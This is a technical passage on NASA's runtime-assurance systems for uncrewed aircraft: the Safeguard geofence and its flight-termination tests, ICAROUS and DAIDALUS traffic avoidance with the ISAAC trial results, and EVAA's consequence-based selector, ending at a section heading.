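Safeguard has two control outputs, a warning line and a terminate line, and each reads either "compliant" or "violation". Both start in "violation" and switch to "compliant" only when Safeguard has enough evidence that the drone is within its limits, which keeps the drone from taking off before Safeguard is ready.

The warning line goes to whatever is flying the drone, which may be the autopilot or a planner such as ICAROUS that can find a way around the hazard. The terminate line goes to a separate mechanism, because the autopilot may have failed by then. The operator or regulator decides before the flight what termination will mean, so Safeguard does not work out the best response during it.

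Cutting a battery cable is enough to end an electric multirotor's flight. Langley did this with a type of electrically fired cutter made for bomb disposal. Choking the fuel line stops a petrol engine. A sailplane or flying wing would glide too far without power, so its termination mechanism has to force the ailerons to opposite extremes and the rudder fully to one side, using wiring and power independent of the autopilot. Near people, the mechanism might stop the motors and open a parachute.

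Cutting the power is an unusually robust fallback because a falling multirotor, unlike a fighter in an automatic pull-up, needs neither sensors nor flight controls. The fallback still works if the autopilot or a motor has failed, as long as the power cutter fires. However, Safeguard cannot return control afterwards.

### Flight tests from 2015 to 2018

Langley flew the first prototype on several rotorcraft with different autopilots and in some of these flights cut the power to the motors. It then planned a broader campaign. Young, Dill and colleagues, in *SAFEGUARD*, the 2017 progress paper, set five objectives, and that paper and later ones show how far the flights met them:

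| Objective | What the flights covered |
|---|---|
| Work on different types of drone | Many multirotors, then a fixed-wing drone without a termination |
| Work with poor or no GPS | Flights close to buildings, where reception was degraded |
| Try other ways of ending a flight | Power cuts and forced landings |
| Connect to NASA's drone traffic management system | Flights with a live connection |
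| Work beyond the pilot's line of sight | Flights out of the ground station's sight, with the safety pilot following in a vehicle |

Young and colleagues gave detailed results for two sets of flights over Langley's campus by an octocopter, a drone with eight rotors. In one set, the drone carried Safeguard without it being connected to anything. The drone crossed the edge of a rectangular region many times to trigger every output, and the team found no false alarms or missed detections. The warnings came farther from the edge when the drone approached faster, as they should.

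In the other set, Safeguard could act. The octocopter flew along Dryden Street at 30 metres and 8 metres per second towards a stay-out zone over a road junction. At the warning it stopped and backed away, which the team called a bounce. It tried the route again and bounced twice more. These later warnings came closer to the zone because the drone was flying more slowly. The team then repeated the flight with a simulated autopilot failure, so that the drone did not respond to the warning. Safeguard sent the terminate signal and the drone landed outside the zone.

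That landing was weaker evidence than a power cut would have been. In many tests, Langley connected the terminate line to an automatic landing to spare its aircraft. *Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations*, by Moore, Balachandran and colleagues, describes the wiring in a larger series of flights. Both of Safeguard's lines ran to ICAROUS, which commanded the autopilot to back away or land. These flights tested whether Safeguard sent the right signal at the right time, but not whether it could end a flight after the autopilot had failed, because the landing depended on a working autopilot.

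The series ran from June 2017 to March 2018 and totalled 123 flights, 92 of which used Safeguard, according to the log. In one of the last flights, the team deliberately put a waypoint outside the stay-in region. Safeguard's warnings triggered several bounces, after which ICAROUS abandoned the waypoint and sent the drone to the next one. Without that step, a drone could keep bouncing until its battery ran down.

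Moore and colleagues again saw no false alarms or missed detections, although they had not yet completed a detailed analysis. If the flights are treated as independent trials, 92 flights without a false alarm show, at 95 percent confidence, only that false alarms occur in fewer than about one flight in 30. A delivery company would soon remove the device if it lost one drone to false alarms in every 30 flights.

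*Small Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Testing of Enabling Vehicle Technologies* (Glaab, Dolph and colleagues, 2018) reports two flights at Beaver Dam Airpark in Elberon, Virginia, with Safeguard aboard a Tempest, an electric fixed-wing aircraft with a three-metre wingspan. The flights were probably on 30 November 2017, although the paper's text and its flight log number them differently. Safeguard again had no control of the aircraft. Over 23.5 and 22.8 minutes in the air, it took 1,410 and 1,370 position measurements and correctly classed every one as inside or outside an irregular stay-in region. The closest was 15 centimetres from the boundary.

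This is good evidence that the geometry works at speeds of up to 32.6 metres per second. Because the check used Safeguard's own position readings, it does not show that Safeguard knew the drone's true position to within 15 centimetres. The flights also revealed little about ε, because the region was so small for such a fast aircraft that the warning and terminate signals could change only as the Tempest slowed and descended to land. Glaab and colleagues recommended studying how fixed-wing drones actually fall after a termination.

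### Two drones that Safeguard brought down

The best evidence on the fallback comes from preparations for a competition, the Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration (SAND). Small businesses were to fly autonomous drones over a mock disaster scene in Hampton, Virginia, looking for mannequins, flooded ground and a simulated broken power line. Each drone would carry Safeguard, which would record the drone's track for scoring and end the flight if the drone strayed.

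Langley flew 48 test flights totalling four hours. The drones flew at up to 5 metres per second and 30 metres high, searching a 50-metre square whose nearest edge was about 27 metres from the fence. The team used a wire cutter instead of heavy-duty relays, which would have been bulky and hot, and built a small interface box to connect it to Safeguard. The cutter severed only the motors' power supply so that the autopilot could keep recording as the drone fell.

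The team armed the system in stages. In six flights that crossed the terminate boundary, the signal only switched on a light. In two more, it triggered a cutter on a dummy wire. After that, the team connected the cutter to the motors.

On the first flight with Safeguard armed, a six-rotor Tarot X6 drone was supposed to search the area and then head for the fence. When the operator switched it from manual to automatic flight, it surged upwards and then began an emergency descent without holding its position. The wind carried it west towards the fence, and Safeguard cut the power while the safety pilot was trying to regain control.

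This unplanned failure is more persuasive than a scripted test. The drone was 39 metres up, descending at about 2.5 metres per second and drifting at about 4.5. At those rates, it would have drifted roughly 70 metres before touching down, well past the fence. Only a recovery by the pilot within a few seconds would have kept it inside the fence, so the intervention was probably not a nuisance activation.

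The team then carried out the planned termination with a DJI S1000, an eight-rotor drone. The drone finished its search and flew straight at the fence at 30 metres. Safeguard cut the power, and the drone fell into a net the team had placed at the expected landing point. In NASA's *Crashing into Safe Autonomous Flight*, Lou Glaab of Langley described the drone as damaged but potentially repairable.

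Comparing the two falls shows how well the calculation worked. The distances in the fifth and sixth rows come from applying the ballistic formula to the team's figures.

| | Tarot X6 | DJI S1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Height when the power was cut | 39 m | 28.5 m |
| Horizontal speed | 4.2 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
| Wind | 8 knots | 6 knots |
| Acceleration allowance, horizontal | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Fall distance without any allowance | 11 m | 12 m |
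| Fall distance with the allowance | about 15 m | about 18 m |
| Actual distance | about 17 m | about 15 m |

The S1000 fell short of its forecast, but the Tarot went about 3 metres farther than the acceleration allowance covered, so the ballistic part of ε was not the farthest the drone could travel at that moment. The Tarot still landed inside the fence, according to an estimate from its path and photographs, which was needed because the impact cut off its records. Other allowances, probably the one for navigation error, must have made up the difference.

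Wind was the most likely cause. In 2016, Dill, Young and Hayhurst had not yet included wind in the calculation. They suggested assuming the worst forecast wind or forbidding take-off above a set wind speed. Geuther and colleagues' measurements, adjusted to a fall from 30 metres, showed that the two drones had travelled an extra 0.57 metres, on average, for each knot of wind. At the competition's limit of 15 knots, that comes to 8.6 metres, so the team chose a landing buffer of 10 metres and kept the allowance for sudden accelerations.

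The team got a similar answer by fitting an existing NASA drift model to the two falls and then varying the wind and drag. The longest simulated fall covered 22.5 metres, just beyond the 22.4 metres of the plain ballistic distance plus the buffer. With the recommended acceleration allowance of 2 metres per second squared, Safeguard would put the terminate boundary at about 26 metres before adding any navigation error. That distance is adequate, but the estimate is based on two falls in light winds. It also nearly fills the 27-metre gap at the original site, leaving almost no room for a warning. The later venue, a speedway, had a 40-metre gap, but the team did no test flights with the larger fence.

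### Whether a crash inside the fence is safer

Safeguard's fallback depends on the assumption that a drone does less harm by falling inside the fence than by leaving it. This assumption is well founded over an empty field beside a busy road, but weaker in several other situations.

Both test drones reached about 17 metres per second on the way down. A 7-kilogram drone at that speed carries about 1,000 joules, enough to kill someone. The fence doesn't protect people inside it, so the operator has to keep the stay-in region empty of people or draw stay-out zones around them. In their 2018 paper, Dill and colleagues accepted a simple power cut over an uninhabited field but expected a more complex response, such as a parachute, near populated areas.

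A parachute makes the landing gentler but lets the drone drift farther, so it requires a larger buffer. A drone descending by parachute from 120 metres at 5 metres per second takes 24 seconds to land. In a 5-metre-per-second wind, it drifts 120 metres, compared with 74 metres in the earlier example. Populated areas have the least room for this larger buffer. In later tests, NASA addressed the choice of fallback by estimating the risk during flight.

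The measured drift applies to falls from 30 metres. From 120 metres, a drone with a top falling speed of 17 metres per second would take about eight seconds to land, compared with 4.9 seconds in the simple formula. Drag shortens the drone's forward travel but also slows its fall, so the wind pushes it for longer. A calculation that leaves out both drag and wind may therefore underestimate how far the drone travels.

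**Large or gliding aircraft.** Safeguard grew out of work that included a case study of a 1,000-pound unmanned helicopter over farmland. An aircraft that large can do great damage where it lands, and losing it is expensive even if nobody is hurt. Pieces may also fly beyond the fence. Young and colleagues suggested that operators could allow for debris when choosing ρ, but ρ moves only the warning boundary. To keep the debris inside, the operator would have to enlarge ε or redraw the hard boundary farther in. An aircraft that glides 10 metres forward for every metre it descends could cover 1.2 kilometres from a height of 120 metres, so cutting its power would be useless unless the control surfaces also forced it down. The case for ending the flight also fails if anyone is on board.

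A needless termination by Safeguard destroys the drone and drops it at a place nobody chose, whereas a needless ground collision recovery delays a fighter pilot by a few seconds. The competition version sent the terminate signal if either GPS source failed, which favors containment but makes needless terminations more likely. If each source failed independently once in 1,000 flights, the drone would come down about once in 500. GPS reception also tends to be worst among buildings, where a falling drone is most likely to hit someone. Moore and colleagues had patchy reception at low altitude along a street at Langley.

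Geuther and colleagues found much larger GPS errors with the antennas on a lower tray than on the drone's upper deck, where they had a clear view of the sky. Langley proved parts of the geofence's mathematics and developed the software to a NASA standard for uncrewed space missions, but neither step ensures that an operator installs the antennas well.

### Patents and the search for licensees

NASA planned the SAND competition for August 2020 but postponed it. The team's closeout report, published that September, recommended more flights with the speedway fence and a full rehearsal before the event.

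The competition was meant partly to interest companies in the technology. NASA already held a patent on it, *Assured Geo-Containment System for Unmanned Aircraft* (Dill, Smalling and Young, 2019), granted that November. Unmanned Airspace's *NASA seeks companies to commercialize its Safeguard no-fly zone technology* reports an early appeal for licensees. NASA advertised again in *Technology Transfer Opportunity* (2022), offering exclusive or non-exclusive rights but no funding. It was still inviting companies to apply in a later notice (NASA, 2024), with replies due in April 2025. None of these notices names a licensee or a product, though a company may still have taken a licence.

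The hardware may have been one obstacle. In 2016 Langley hoped to shrink Safeguard to eight ounces and about one by two by three inches. A year later, Young and colleagues reported that little work had gone into making the hardware rugged and that size, weight, power and cost still had to come down.

The 2022 notice also described Safeguard as taking action to "guarantee the perimeters are not breached", but the flights had not demonstrated such a guarantee. In the two measured power cuts, the multirotors were moving at about 5 metres per second, and one fell farther than its settings had allowed for.

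NASA continued to develop the idea after the competition work ended. In February 2025 it received another patent, *Assured geo-containment and conformance enforcement system for air, ground, and marine vehicles*, by Dill, Smalling and colleagues (2025). A car or boat is simpler to stop than an aircraft because it does not fall when it loses power, although it can still coast or drift across a boundary.

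## ICAROUS, a guard that plans a way around the hazard

Safeguard's warning helps only if something on the drone can respond to it. In many of Langley's test flights, that was ICAROUS, software also developed at Langley that runs on a small companion computer beside the autopilot. When the drone is about to cross a geofence or lose well-clear separation from another aircraft, ICAROUS takes over the steering, flies a detour and then resumes the mission. It was designed for flights beyond the pilot's sight, where nobody can steer around a hazard by eye.

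### From one program to a set of services

Consiglio, Muñoz and colleagues described the first version of the software in *ICAROUS* in 2016, when the team was preparing it to inspect power lines. The software kept the drone at a set distance from the line, monitored geofences and traffic, and returned the drone to the last inspected stretch after a detour so that the inspection had no gaps. It assumed the area held no unexpected trees, birds or people.

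This version handled a conflict, meaning a predicted violation, in four stages:

1. A detector finds the conflict.
2. A resolver computes ranges of manoeuvres that would avoid it and that the drone is able to fly.
3. An optimiser picks the manoeuvre in those ranges that best suits the mission. It may be too complex for anyone to verify.
4. A final check confirms that the choice meets the safety criteria.

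The last three stages form a small runtime guard of their own. The optimiser is the untrusted controller, the final check is its monitor, and any unoptimised manoeuvre from the resolver can serve as the fallback. In one flight test the software found no safe turn, so an earlier claim by Consiglio and colleagues, that a correct manoeuvre always exists if the optimiser fails, was too strong.

The second version, which Balachandran, Muñoz and colleagues presented in 2018, split the program into separate applications. Monitors check for conflicts with geofences, traffic and the flight plan. Resolvers compute ways to resolve them, mission applications do the drone's job, and a decision application chooses what to do next. Each application publishes its results on a message bus, and the others read what they need. The bus comes from the core Flight System, software that NASA's Goddard Space Flight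 Center developed for spacecraft.

With this arrangement, engineers can add a monitor for a new hazard without rewriting the rest, but they must supply a resolver for it. Balachandran and colleagues gave a battery monitor as an example of future work.

Both versions of ICAROUS send commands, such as a heading to fly or a position to reach, to a commercial autopilot rather than controlling the motors directly. The commands travel over MAVLink, a widely used drone messaging protocol.

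### How DAIDALUS finds a safe heading

ICAROUS relies on a separate Langley library, DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems), to avoid other aircraft. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues designed the library to advise the remote pilots of large drones, as they explain in *DAIDALUS*. ICAROUS flies the manoeuvres without waiting for a pilot.

DAIDALUS first needs an exact definition of well clear. Let s be the drone's horizontal position relative to the other aircraft, known as the intruder, and v its relative velocity. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, the time to their closest approach and the distance between them at that moment are

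t = −(s·v)/|v|²

d = |s + tv|

A third quantity, modified tau, is a rough estimate of the time to closest approach. For aircraft that are getting closer, it is

τ = (D² − |s|²)/(s·v)

where D is the distance threshold. It falls to zero when the aircraft are D apart. They lose well clear horizontally if |s| ≤ D, or if d ≤ D and τ lies between zero and a time threshold T. A violation also requires them to be too close vertically.

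By default, D is 4,000 feet (1,219 metres), T is 35 seconds and the vertical threshold is 450 feet. The time threshold makes the protected space grow with closing speed. Two aircraft meeting head-on stop being well clear about 1.9 kilometres apart if they close at 30 metres per second, and about 3.9 kilometres apart at 100 metres per second. These distances suit large aircraft in controlled airspace, and Langley used much smaller ones for small drones.

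DAIDALUS then tests possible manoeuvres. For turns, it checks directions to the left and right of the drone's current one, in steps of one degree by default. For each direction, it projects the drone through the turn and then along a straight line, and the intruder straight ahead. If the two would lose well clear within the lookahead time, it marks that direction as unsafe. If they would lose well clear during the turn itself, it also rules out every larger turn on that side. It repeats this for each intruder and combines the results. It can do the same for changes of speed and climb rate.

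When every option is unsafe or the aircraft are already too close, DAIDALUS looks for manoeuvres that regain well clear in the shortest time while keeping a smaller minimum separation.

### One encounter from detection to resumed mission

This worked example uses speeds and settings from one of Langley's flight tests. A drone flies east at 10 metres per second. An intruder flies west at 20 metres per second, on a parallel track 152 metres to the north. D is 305 metres (1,000 feet), T is zero, and ICAROUS acts when a violation is 20 seconds away.

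When the aircraft are 1,200 metres apart along their tracks, they will pass each other in 40 seconds, only 152 metres apart. They will cross the 305-metre threshold in about 31 seconds, so ICAROUS does nothing yet. Eleven seconds later the gap has shrunk to 864 metres and the violation is 20 seconds away. The traffic monitor publishes the conflict, and the decision application overrides the mission. If the drone could turn instantly, DAIDALUS would predict these results:

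| Change of heading | Closest approach | Well clear? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152 m | No |
| 20° right | 251 m | No |
| 40° right | 344 m | Yes |
| 40° left | 47 m | No |
| 90° left | 250 m | No |

The smallest right turn that works is about 32 degrees. Left turns take the drone across the intruder's path, and none of them keeps the two aircraft 305 metres apart.

Suppose ICAROUS commands the 40-degree turn. The aircraft pass 28 seconds later, when the drone is about 180 metres off its route. ICAROUS keeps the drone on its detour until the conflict is over and turning back would not cause a new one. It then steers the drone towards the next waypoint and returns the autopilot to its stored mission. If ICAROUS did not check the turn back first, the drone could turn towards the intruder as soon as the first conflict cleared, and then have to turn away again.

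### Geofences and detours

ICAROUS can accept new or changed geofences during a flight, whereas Safeguard uses only those loaded beforehand. A library called PolyCARP tests whether the drone is inside a fence by drawing a line outwards from the drone's position and counting how many edges of the fence polygon the line crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. The geofence monitor also projects the drone's current course forward and publishes the time left before a violation and a safe position to fly to.

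Balachandran and colleagues call moving to that safe position a tactical resolution, a simple manoeuvre that prevents one conflict but doesn't account for later ones. A strategic resolution is a new route. To find one, ICAROUS can search a grid of points for a short path (the A* method), grow a tree of random branches until one reaches the goal, or fit a smooth curve around the obstacle. The planners can account for both geofences and moving traffic.

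Langley tested rerouting over its own streets with a flight planned straight through two closed road junctions. On 9 February 2018, according to Moore and colleagues, an octocopter flying at 8 metres per second and a height of 40 metres went around both junctions on the way out and back. The flight showed that the planner could avoid known, fixed obstacles, which are the easiest kind because they leave plenty of time to plan.

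### When conflicts coincide

In the worked example, a geofence just south of the drone's route would block the right turns that avoid the intruder. A tactical maneuver chosen only to avoid traffic could take the drone across the fence, and one chosen only to avoid the fence could turn it towards the intruder.

The 2016 version ranked its functions in a fixed hierarchy. In the 2018 version, each monitor describes the conflict it reports, including its severity, the time until the violation and the point after which the drone can no longer avoid it. The decision application sorts the conflicts by these descriptions and calls the matching resolvers. It follows a separate set of rules for each phase of flight, from take-off to landing, and ignores commands from the mission applications until every conflict is resolved.

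Balachandran and colleagues let the sorting order be set for each mission. This makes the software adaptable, but whoever configures it has to decide whether a fence two seconds away, which is more urgent, outranks an aircraft ten seconds away, which may be more dangerous. A resolver that handles both conflicts together avoids this choice, provided that a route around both exists.

### What the detour depends on

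Often there is no route around the hazard. NASA's manual for the second version of DAIDALUS describes what the library returns when it finds no resolution in a given direction, for example because the drone cannot turn or accelerate enough. The library can also calculate the last moment at which each type of manoeuvre would still work. A guard needs to know that time to avoid switching too late, but the calculation is only as accurate as the forecast it uses.

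The forecast assumes the intruder flies straight. An intruder flying at 50 metres per second that begins a gentle turn of 3 degrees per second will be about 500 metres from its predicted position after 20 seconds, more than the 305-metre threshold in the example. DAIDALUS corrects the forecast with each new position report, but by then the drone has less time to avoid the intruder.

Those reports also have to be accurate. DAIDALUS does not filter them or combine reports from different sensors, so the program that calls it must do both. If a report is late, DAIDALUS can project the last known position forward in a straight line. The second version can also allow for stated errors in position and speed.

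Planning also takes time, and a drone and a light aircraft closing at 60 metres per second lose 60 metres of separation for every second the planner runs. Balachandran and colleagues compared the routes their planners produced, but not how long the planners took to produce them. Traffic avoidance depends less on planning time because DAIDALUS tests a limited set of simple manoeuvres. NASA also proved much of the mathematics behind DAIDALUS, under assumptions about how the aircraft move.

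ICAROUS relies on the autopilot to fly the detour. It takes control by putting the autopilot into "guided" mode, in which the autopilot follows outside commands, and gives control back by restoring "auto" mode. In the terms used for other guards, the autopilot is therefore part of the untrusted controller, the switch and the fallback, so a fault that freezes it disables all three. Under Nagarajan and colleagues' rule for the parts of a guard, the autopilot would then need the costly assurance that a guard is supposed to make unnecessary.

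ICAROUS needs no flight controls of its own and can work with many existing drones. A needless detour uses only some extra time and battery charge, so ICAROUS can act early and use wide margins. Langley's 2016 design paired it with Safeguard in case the drone did not respond.

### Early encounters with other drones

For its first traffic tests, Langley fitted drones with short-range radios designed for cars. The radios broadcast each drone's position and velocity. The protected space was a cylinder 12 metres in radius and 100 metres high. ICAROUS steered around one drone parked on the ground and others in the air.

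On 28 March 2018, an octocopter flying at 3 metres per second met another drone crossing its route at 6 metres per second. The team kept them 20 metres apart in height for safety, but ICAROUS considered only turns. It first commanded a 90-degree turn, then reversed the octocopter's course, and finally resumed the route. Moore and colleagues presented this as a successful avoidance, but their replay shows the octocopter violating the 12-metre limit at one point, with DAIDALUS searching for a recovery manoeuvre. The encounter demonstrated recovery more clearly than staying well clear.

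### The ISAAC tests

Langley's most informative traffic trial was the ICAROUS Sense and Avoid Characterization, or ISAAC. In *Sense and Avoid Characterization of the Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations*, Consiglio, Duffy and colleagues (2019) first simulated a quadcopter with distance thresholds from 300 to 2,000 feet and up to 25 seconds of warning, then used the results to choose settings for the flights.

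The guarded aircraft was a DJI S1000 octocopter flying at 10 metres per second. It met either a Tempest, the small fixed-wing drone that had also carried Safeguard, or a Cirrus SR22 with a pilot aboard. The intruders approached head-on or at right angles and did not react to the octocopter. They broadcast their positions by ADS-B, the radio system that many crewed aircraft use.

The team set the distance threshold at 1,000 or 2,000 feet. The alerting time and the time threshold T always added up to 20 seconds. The alerting time is how long before a predicted violation ICAROUS acts, and T enlarges the protected space. ICAROUS could turn the octocopter but not make it climb, descend or change speed. A run counted as a loss of separation if the aircraft passed closer than the distance threshold.

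| | Tempest drone | Cirrus SR22 |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's speed | 20 m/s | 100 knots (about 51 m/s) |
| Closing speed, head-on | 30 m/s | about 60 m/s |
| Successful test runs | 16 | 26 |
| Losses of separation | 0 | 16 |

The losses ranged from 14 to 1,000 feet inside the threshold. They were failures to keep a chosen margin, not collisions. Observers on the ground thought the margins were very conservative.

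Consiglio and colleagues attributed 15 of the 16 losses to the test site and to settings that did not suit such a fast intruder. Safety rules kept the octocopter within its operators' sight, so some encounters began close to the threshold or already inside it. Acting earlier reduced the losses more than enlarging the protected space did. ICAROUS seemed effective in every encounter tested with 2,000 feet and a full 20 seconds of alerting time.

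A simple calculation shows why the settings mattered so much, and why that last result may not apply more widely. Suppose an aircraft flies straight at the octocopter at 50 metres per second, the threshold is 305 metres and ICAROUS acts 20 seconds before the violation. The two are then 305 + 20 × 60 = 1,505 metres apart. Even with an instant turn in the best direction, the octocopter can only increase the closest approach to

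1,505 × 10/50 = 301 m

which is just short of the threshold. The ratio 10/50 is the octocopter's speed divided by the intruder's. With a threshold of 2,000 feet, or 610 metres, the same calculation gives 362 metres, well short of what the octocopter needs.

The head-on runs with a 2,000-foot threshold could succeed because the team had offset the Cirrus's path by 1,000 feet to keep the octocopter's detours within sight. The offset raises the best possible closest approach to about 644 metres, 34 metres more than the threshold. A slow drone directly in the path of a light aircraft would need an earlier warning, a smaller threshold or a change of height.

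The remaining loss had a different cause. The octocopter unexpectedly slowed from 10 metres per second to 0.53, possibly because of a fault in the autopilot. The Cirrus was approaching at 54.5 metres per second. When DAIDALUS computed its guidance, 21 seconds before the closest approach, it found no turn that would work, because turning a nearly stationary drone hardly changes where it will be. It found workable changes of speed and height, but the decision application could not yet use them. The octocopter slowly picked up speed, and ICAROUS commanded its first turn with 16 seconds left. The Cirrus passed 231 metres away.

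This run showed two of the weaknesses of ICAROUS's fallback. The autopilot did not fly the drone as ICAROUS had predicted, and ICAROUS could respond with only one type of manoeuvre. Allowing the drone to climb or descend would fix only the second problem.

### How well the drone could see the traffic

The octocopter's small ADS-B receiver picked up more than 90 percent of the Tempest's messages at full power and more than 95 percent of the Cirrus's. Consiglio and colleagues report that ADS-B errors did not cause any of the losses. They chose ADS-B because it outperformed other sensors, so the results provide little information about cameras or onboard radar, which a drone needs to find aircraft that do not broadcast their position.

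Even this receiver had interruptions of up to 10 seconds that coincided with strong vibration. In 10 seconds, a drone and a light aircraft closing at 60 metres per second would come 600 metres nearer to each other. The receiver also picked up aircraft more than 50 miles away, and unless the operator limited its range, their messages could crowd out those from a nearby aircraft.

If thousands of small drones transmitted at the full 40 watts, they could overload the radio frequency that crewed aircraft depend on. The team therefore reduced the Tempest's transmitter power to 1.3 watts and then to 0.4. At 0.4 watts, the octocopter still received 83 percent of messages within 1,200 metres and avoided the Tempest. The pilot of the Cirrus could see the Tempest's position from at least 8 miles away, or about four minutes' flying time. Earlier research had recommended 0.01 to 0.1 watts for airspace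 with many drones, but the team did not test power that low.

### From primary guard to pilot's backup

ICAROUS later flew in High Density Vertiplex, a NASA project that used small drones to stand in for air taxis at busy landing sites. *High Density Vertiplex Flight Test Report* (McSwain, 2023) covers flights in spring 2022 that included a geofence avoidance test and conflicts between several aircraft. In 2023 the project flew up to five Alta 8 Pro drones at once, each with ICAROUS aboard for detect and avoid. In *High Density Vertiplex*, McSwain, Schaefer and colleagues reported 60 take-offs and landings an hour, counting simulated traffic. Their results concern traffic flow and the crews' work, so they do not update the separation figures from ISAAC.

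The project later flew drones beyond visual range without anyone watching the aircraft or the sky directly. Ground radars and radio receivers tracked the traffic, and ICAROUS was one part of the system for keeping the drones well clear of it.

NASA used ICAROUS as a backup in case human intervention failed. *Safety Case for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (Coldsnow, Glaab and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan for such flights and describes ICAROUS as a secondary device. Staff on the ground monitored the airspace, and each drone had its own pilot. The plan also required an independent system that could interrupt ICAROUS's commands. This was a reasonable precaution because ICAROUS was research software that could steer a drone into danger as well as out of it.

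The software is open source, and NASA's *A Brief Introduction* still describes it as research in progress. The index site Ecosyste.ms lists version 2.2.6, from January 2022, as the current release. NASA's *CRoss-Application Translator for Operational Unmanned Systems (CRATOUS)* makes some ICAROUS functions available to OpenUxAS, AFRL's software for planning surveillance missions with several drones. RTCA included DAIDALUS in its detect-and-avoid standard for large drones as the reference implementation, a working example that developers can compare their own systems against.

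## EVAA and how it chooses between several guards

ICAROUS ranks simultaneous conflicts in an order set for each mission. NASA's Armstrong centre had the same problem with more hazards. An aircraft without a pilot needs guards against terrain, traffic, geofence violations and engine failure, and these guards can respond with opposite manoeuvres. In Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), Mark Skoog, who led the work, gave the example of a traffic guard that steers towards rocks to avoid another aircraft, while the ground guard steers towards that aircraft to avoid the rocks. Armstrong's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) lets only one guard control the aircraft at a time and uses a fixed method to choose it.

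### One monitor for each hazard

EVAA has a separate monitor for each hazard, and the monitors do not consult each other. A conflict goes through these steps:

1. A monitor predicts that the aircraft is about to cross the one boundary it watches.
2. It selects a manoeuvre that would prevent this, such as a left turn.
3. It uses a stored set of rules of behavior to calculate the consequence of not getting control, such as the loss of the aircraft.
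4. It sends the manoeuvre request and the consequence to a selector, which NASA calls the Moral Compass.
5. The selector gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence.
6. Once the hazard has passed, control returns to the mission software, unless another monitor still has a request.

The selector picks the monitor that reports the largest consequence, a comparison simple enough for engineers to test very thoroughly. The moral judgement is all in the rules of behavior, and Skoog stressed that EVAA does not dictate them. A regulator, or whoever has authority over the airspace, would supply them. The rules could even change during a flight, with Tulsa's rules on noise and privacy taking effect when a drone arrives over the city from open country.

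NASA used rules that put human life above property and property above the mission. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, EVAA may in some circumstances let a drone be damaged or destroyed to avoid an aircraft with people aboard.

Skoog applied the ranking to three hazards. A collision with another aircraft counts as loss of life, hitting the ground counts as loss of property, and flying too close to other traffic counts as a breach of good behaviour. This order makes sense only for a drone, because hitting the ground with a pilot aboard also means loss of life. The rules therefore have to change with the aircraft as well as the place.

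### A tower, a no-fly zone and a hillside

The figures in this example are illustrative. A drone flies east at 20 metres per second, 30 metres above the ground, towards a tower 600 feet (183 metres) tall. A no-fly zone begins 10 metres to its left, and the ground to its right rises one metre for every two metres of distance. The drone can climb at 5 metres per second in straight flight but cannot climb in a steep turn.

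Banked at 45 degrees, the drone turns with a radius of V²/g, about 41 metres, so reversing course moves it 82 metres sideways. A right turn would hit the ground, which is 41 metres higher at that distance, and a left turn would clear the ground but enter the no-fly zone. The drone must stay 20 metres from the tower, so it would have to gain 173 metres to climb over it, which takes about 35 seconds and 690 metres of forward flight.

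Like NASA's ground collision software, the ground monitor waits for the last workable escape. It also covers obstacles. A left turn keeps the required clearance if it begins at least 45 metres from the tower. Suppose the rules of behavior assign 1,000 to a death, 100 to the loss of the drone, 10 to entering the zone and 1 to a delayed mission.

| Moment | Ground monitor | Geofence monitor | Control goes to |
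|---|---|---|---|
| 690 m from the tower | No request, because a left turn will still work later | No request | Mission software |
| 45 m from the tower | Turn left (100) | No request | Ground monitor |
| One second into the turn | Turn left (100) | Turn right (10) | Ground monitor |
| Course reversed, 72 m inside the zone | No request | Leave the zone (10) | Geofence monitor |

The drone survives but breaks an airspace rule for several seconds. Now suppose the zone covers a crowd, so the rules assign 1,000 to entering it. One second into the turn, the geofence monitor has the higher consequence and turns the drone right. This keeps the drone out of the zone but takes it within about 9 metres of the tower, less than half the required clearance, and then towards the hillside, so it will probably be lost. The geometry and software are the same in both cases, and the outcome differs only because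 one number in the rules changed.

### Four changes to the ASTM design

The basic design in ASTM's 2017 standard has one monitor, one fallback, one switch and a component that checks the inputs. Hook and Skoog list four ways EVAA differs from this design.

The switch needs a position for each monitor, so EVAA also needs consequences and rules of behavior. In the later design, only the collision monitors request manoeuvres directly. When a monitor for geofences, well clear or obstacle spacing reports a boundary violation, a planner looks for a new route.

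EVAA has an integrity manager in place of an input manager. It checks the sensors and the health of EVAA's own components, compares measurements that ought to agree, and verifies that the system as a whole is behaving sensibly. Hook and Skoog contrast integrity with redundancy. Two satellite receivers provide redundancy, but if both are wrong in the same way, comparing them does not reveal the error.

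In EVAA, a monitor specifies the recovery manoeuvre and the aircraft's existing autopilot flies it, whereas the fallback in the basic design flies the recovery itself. A component called the coupler translates the specified manoeuvre into commands that the autopilot accepts. To move EVAA to another aircraft, engineers need a new coupler and a new model of the aircraft's performance, but they can keep the monitors.

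The first switch chooses between the mission and the monitors, and the second determines what happens when integrity degrades, for example by replacing the mission with a forced landing. The collision monitors keep working during the emergency, so a drone gliding towards a field would still be protected from a tower on the way. The two switches also separate functions that deserve different degrees of confidence, since a forced landing is less certain to succeed than a turn away from a hill.

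The system-level check is the Outer Loop Integrity Verifier (OLIV). It began as the guard for cheap autopilots whose fallback is the human pilot. Skoog and Hook (2019), in *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance*, worked out when such a guard has to hand over control if the autopilot controls only roll. In their model, the aircraft must never bank beyond 90 degrees. Let φ be the bank angle in degrees and p the rate at which it is growing, in degrees per second. The aircraft's natural damping slows the roll, so if nobody corrects it, the bank angle ends at

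φ + p/2

With full opposite control from the first instant, it peaks at

φ + p/2 − 22.5 ln(1 + p/45)

For an aircraft rolling at 60 degrees per second, these give the following limits:

| What the pilot does after the handover | Largest bank angle at which the guard can still wait |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60° |
| Corrects fully after half a second | 69° |
| Corrects fully at once | 79° |

A half-second reaction time reduces the usable flight range by 10 degrees. In EVAA, OLIV must check the monitors as well as the autopilot. Skoog lists three kinds of check: comparing boundaries with each other, detecting monitors whose requests persist, and confirming that the mission is making progress.

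### What the selector takes for granted

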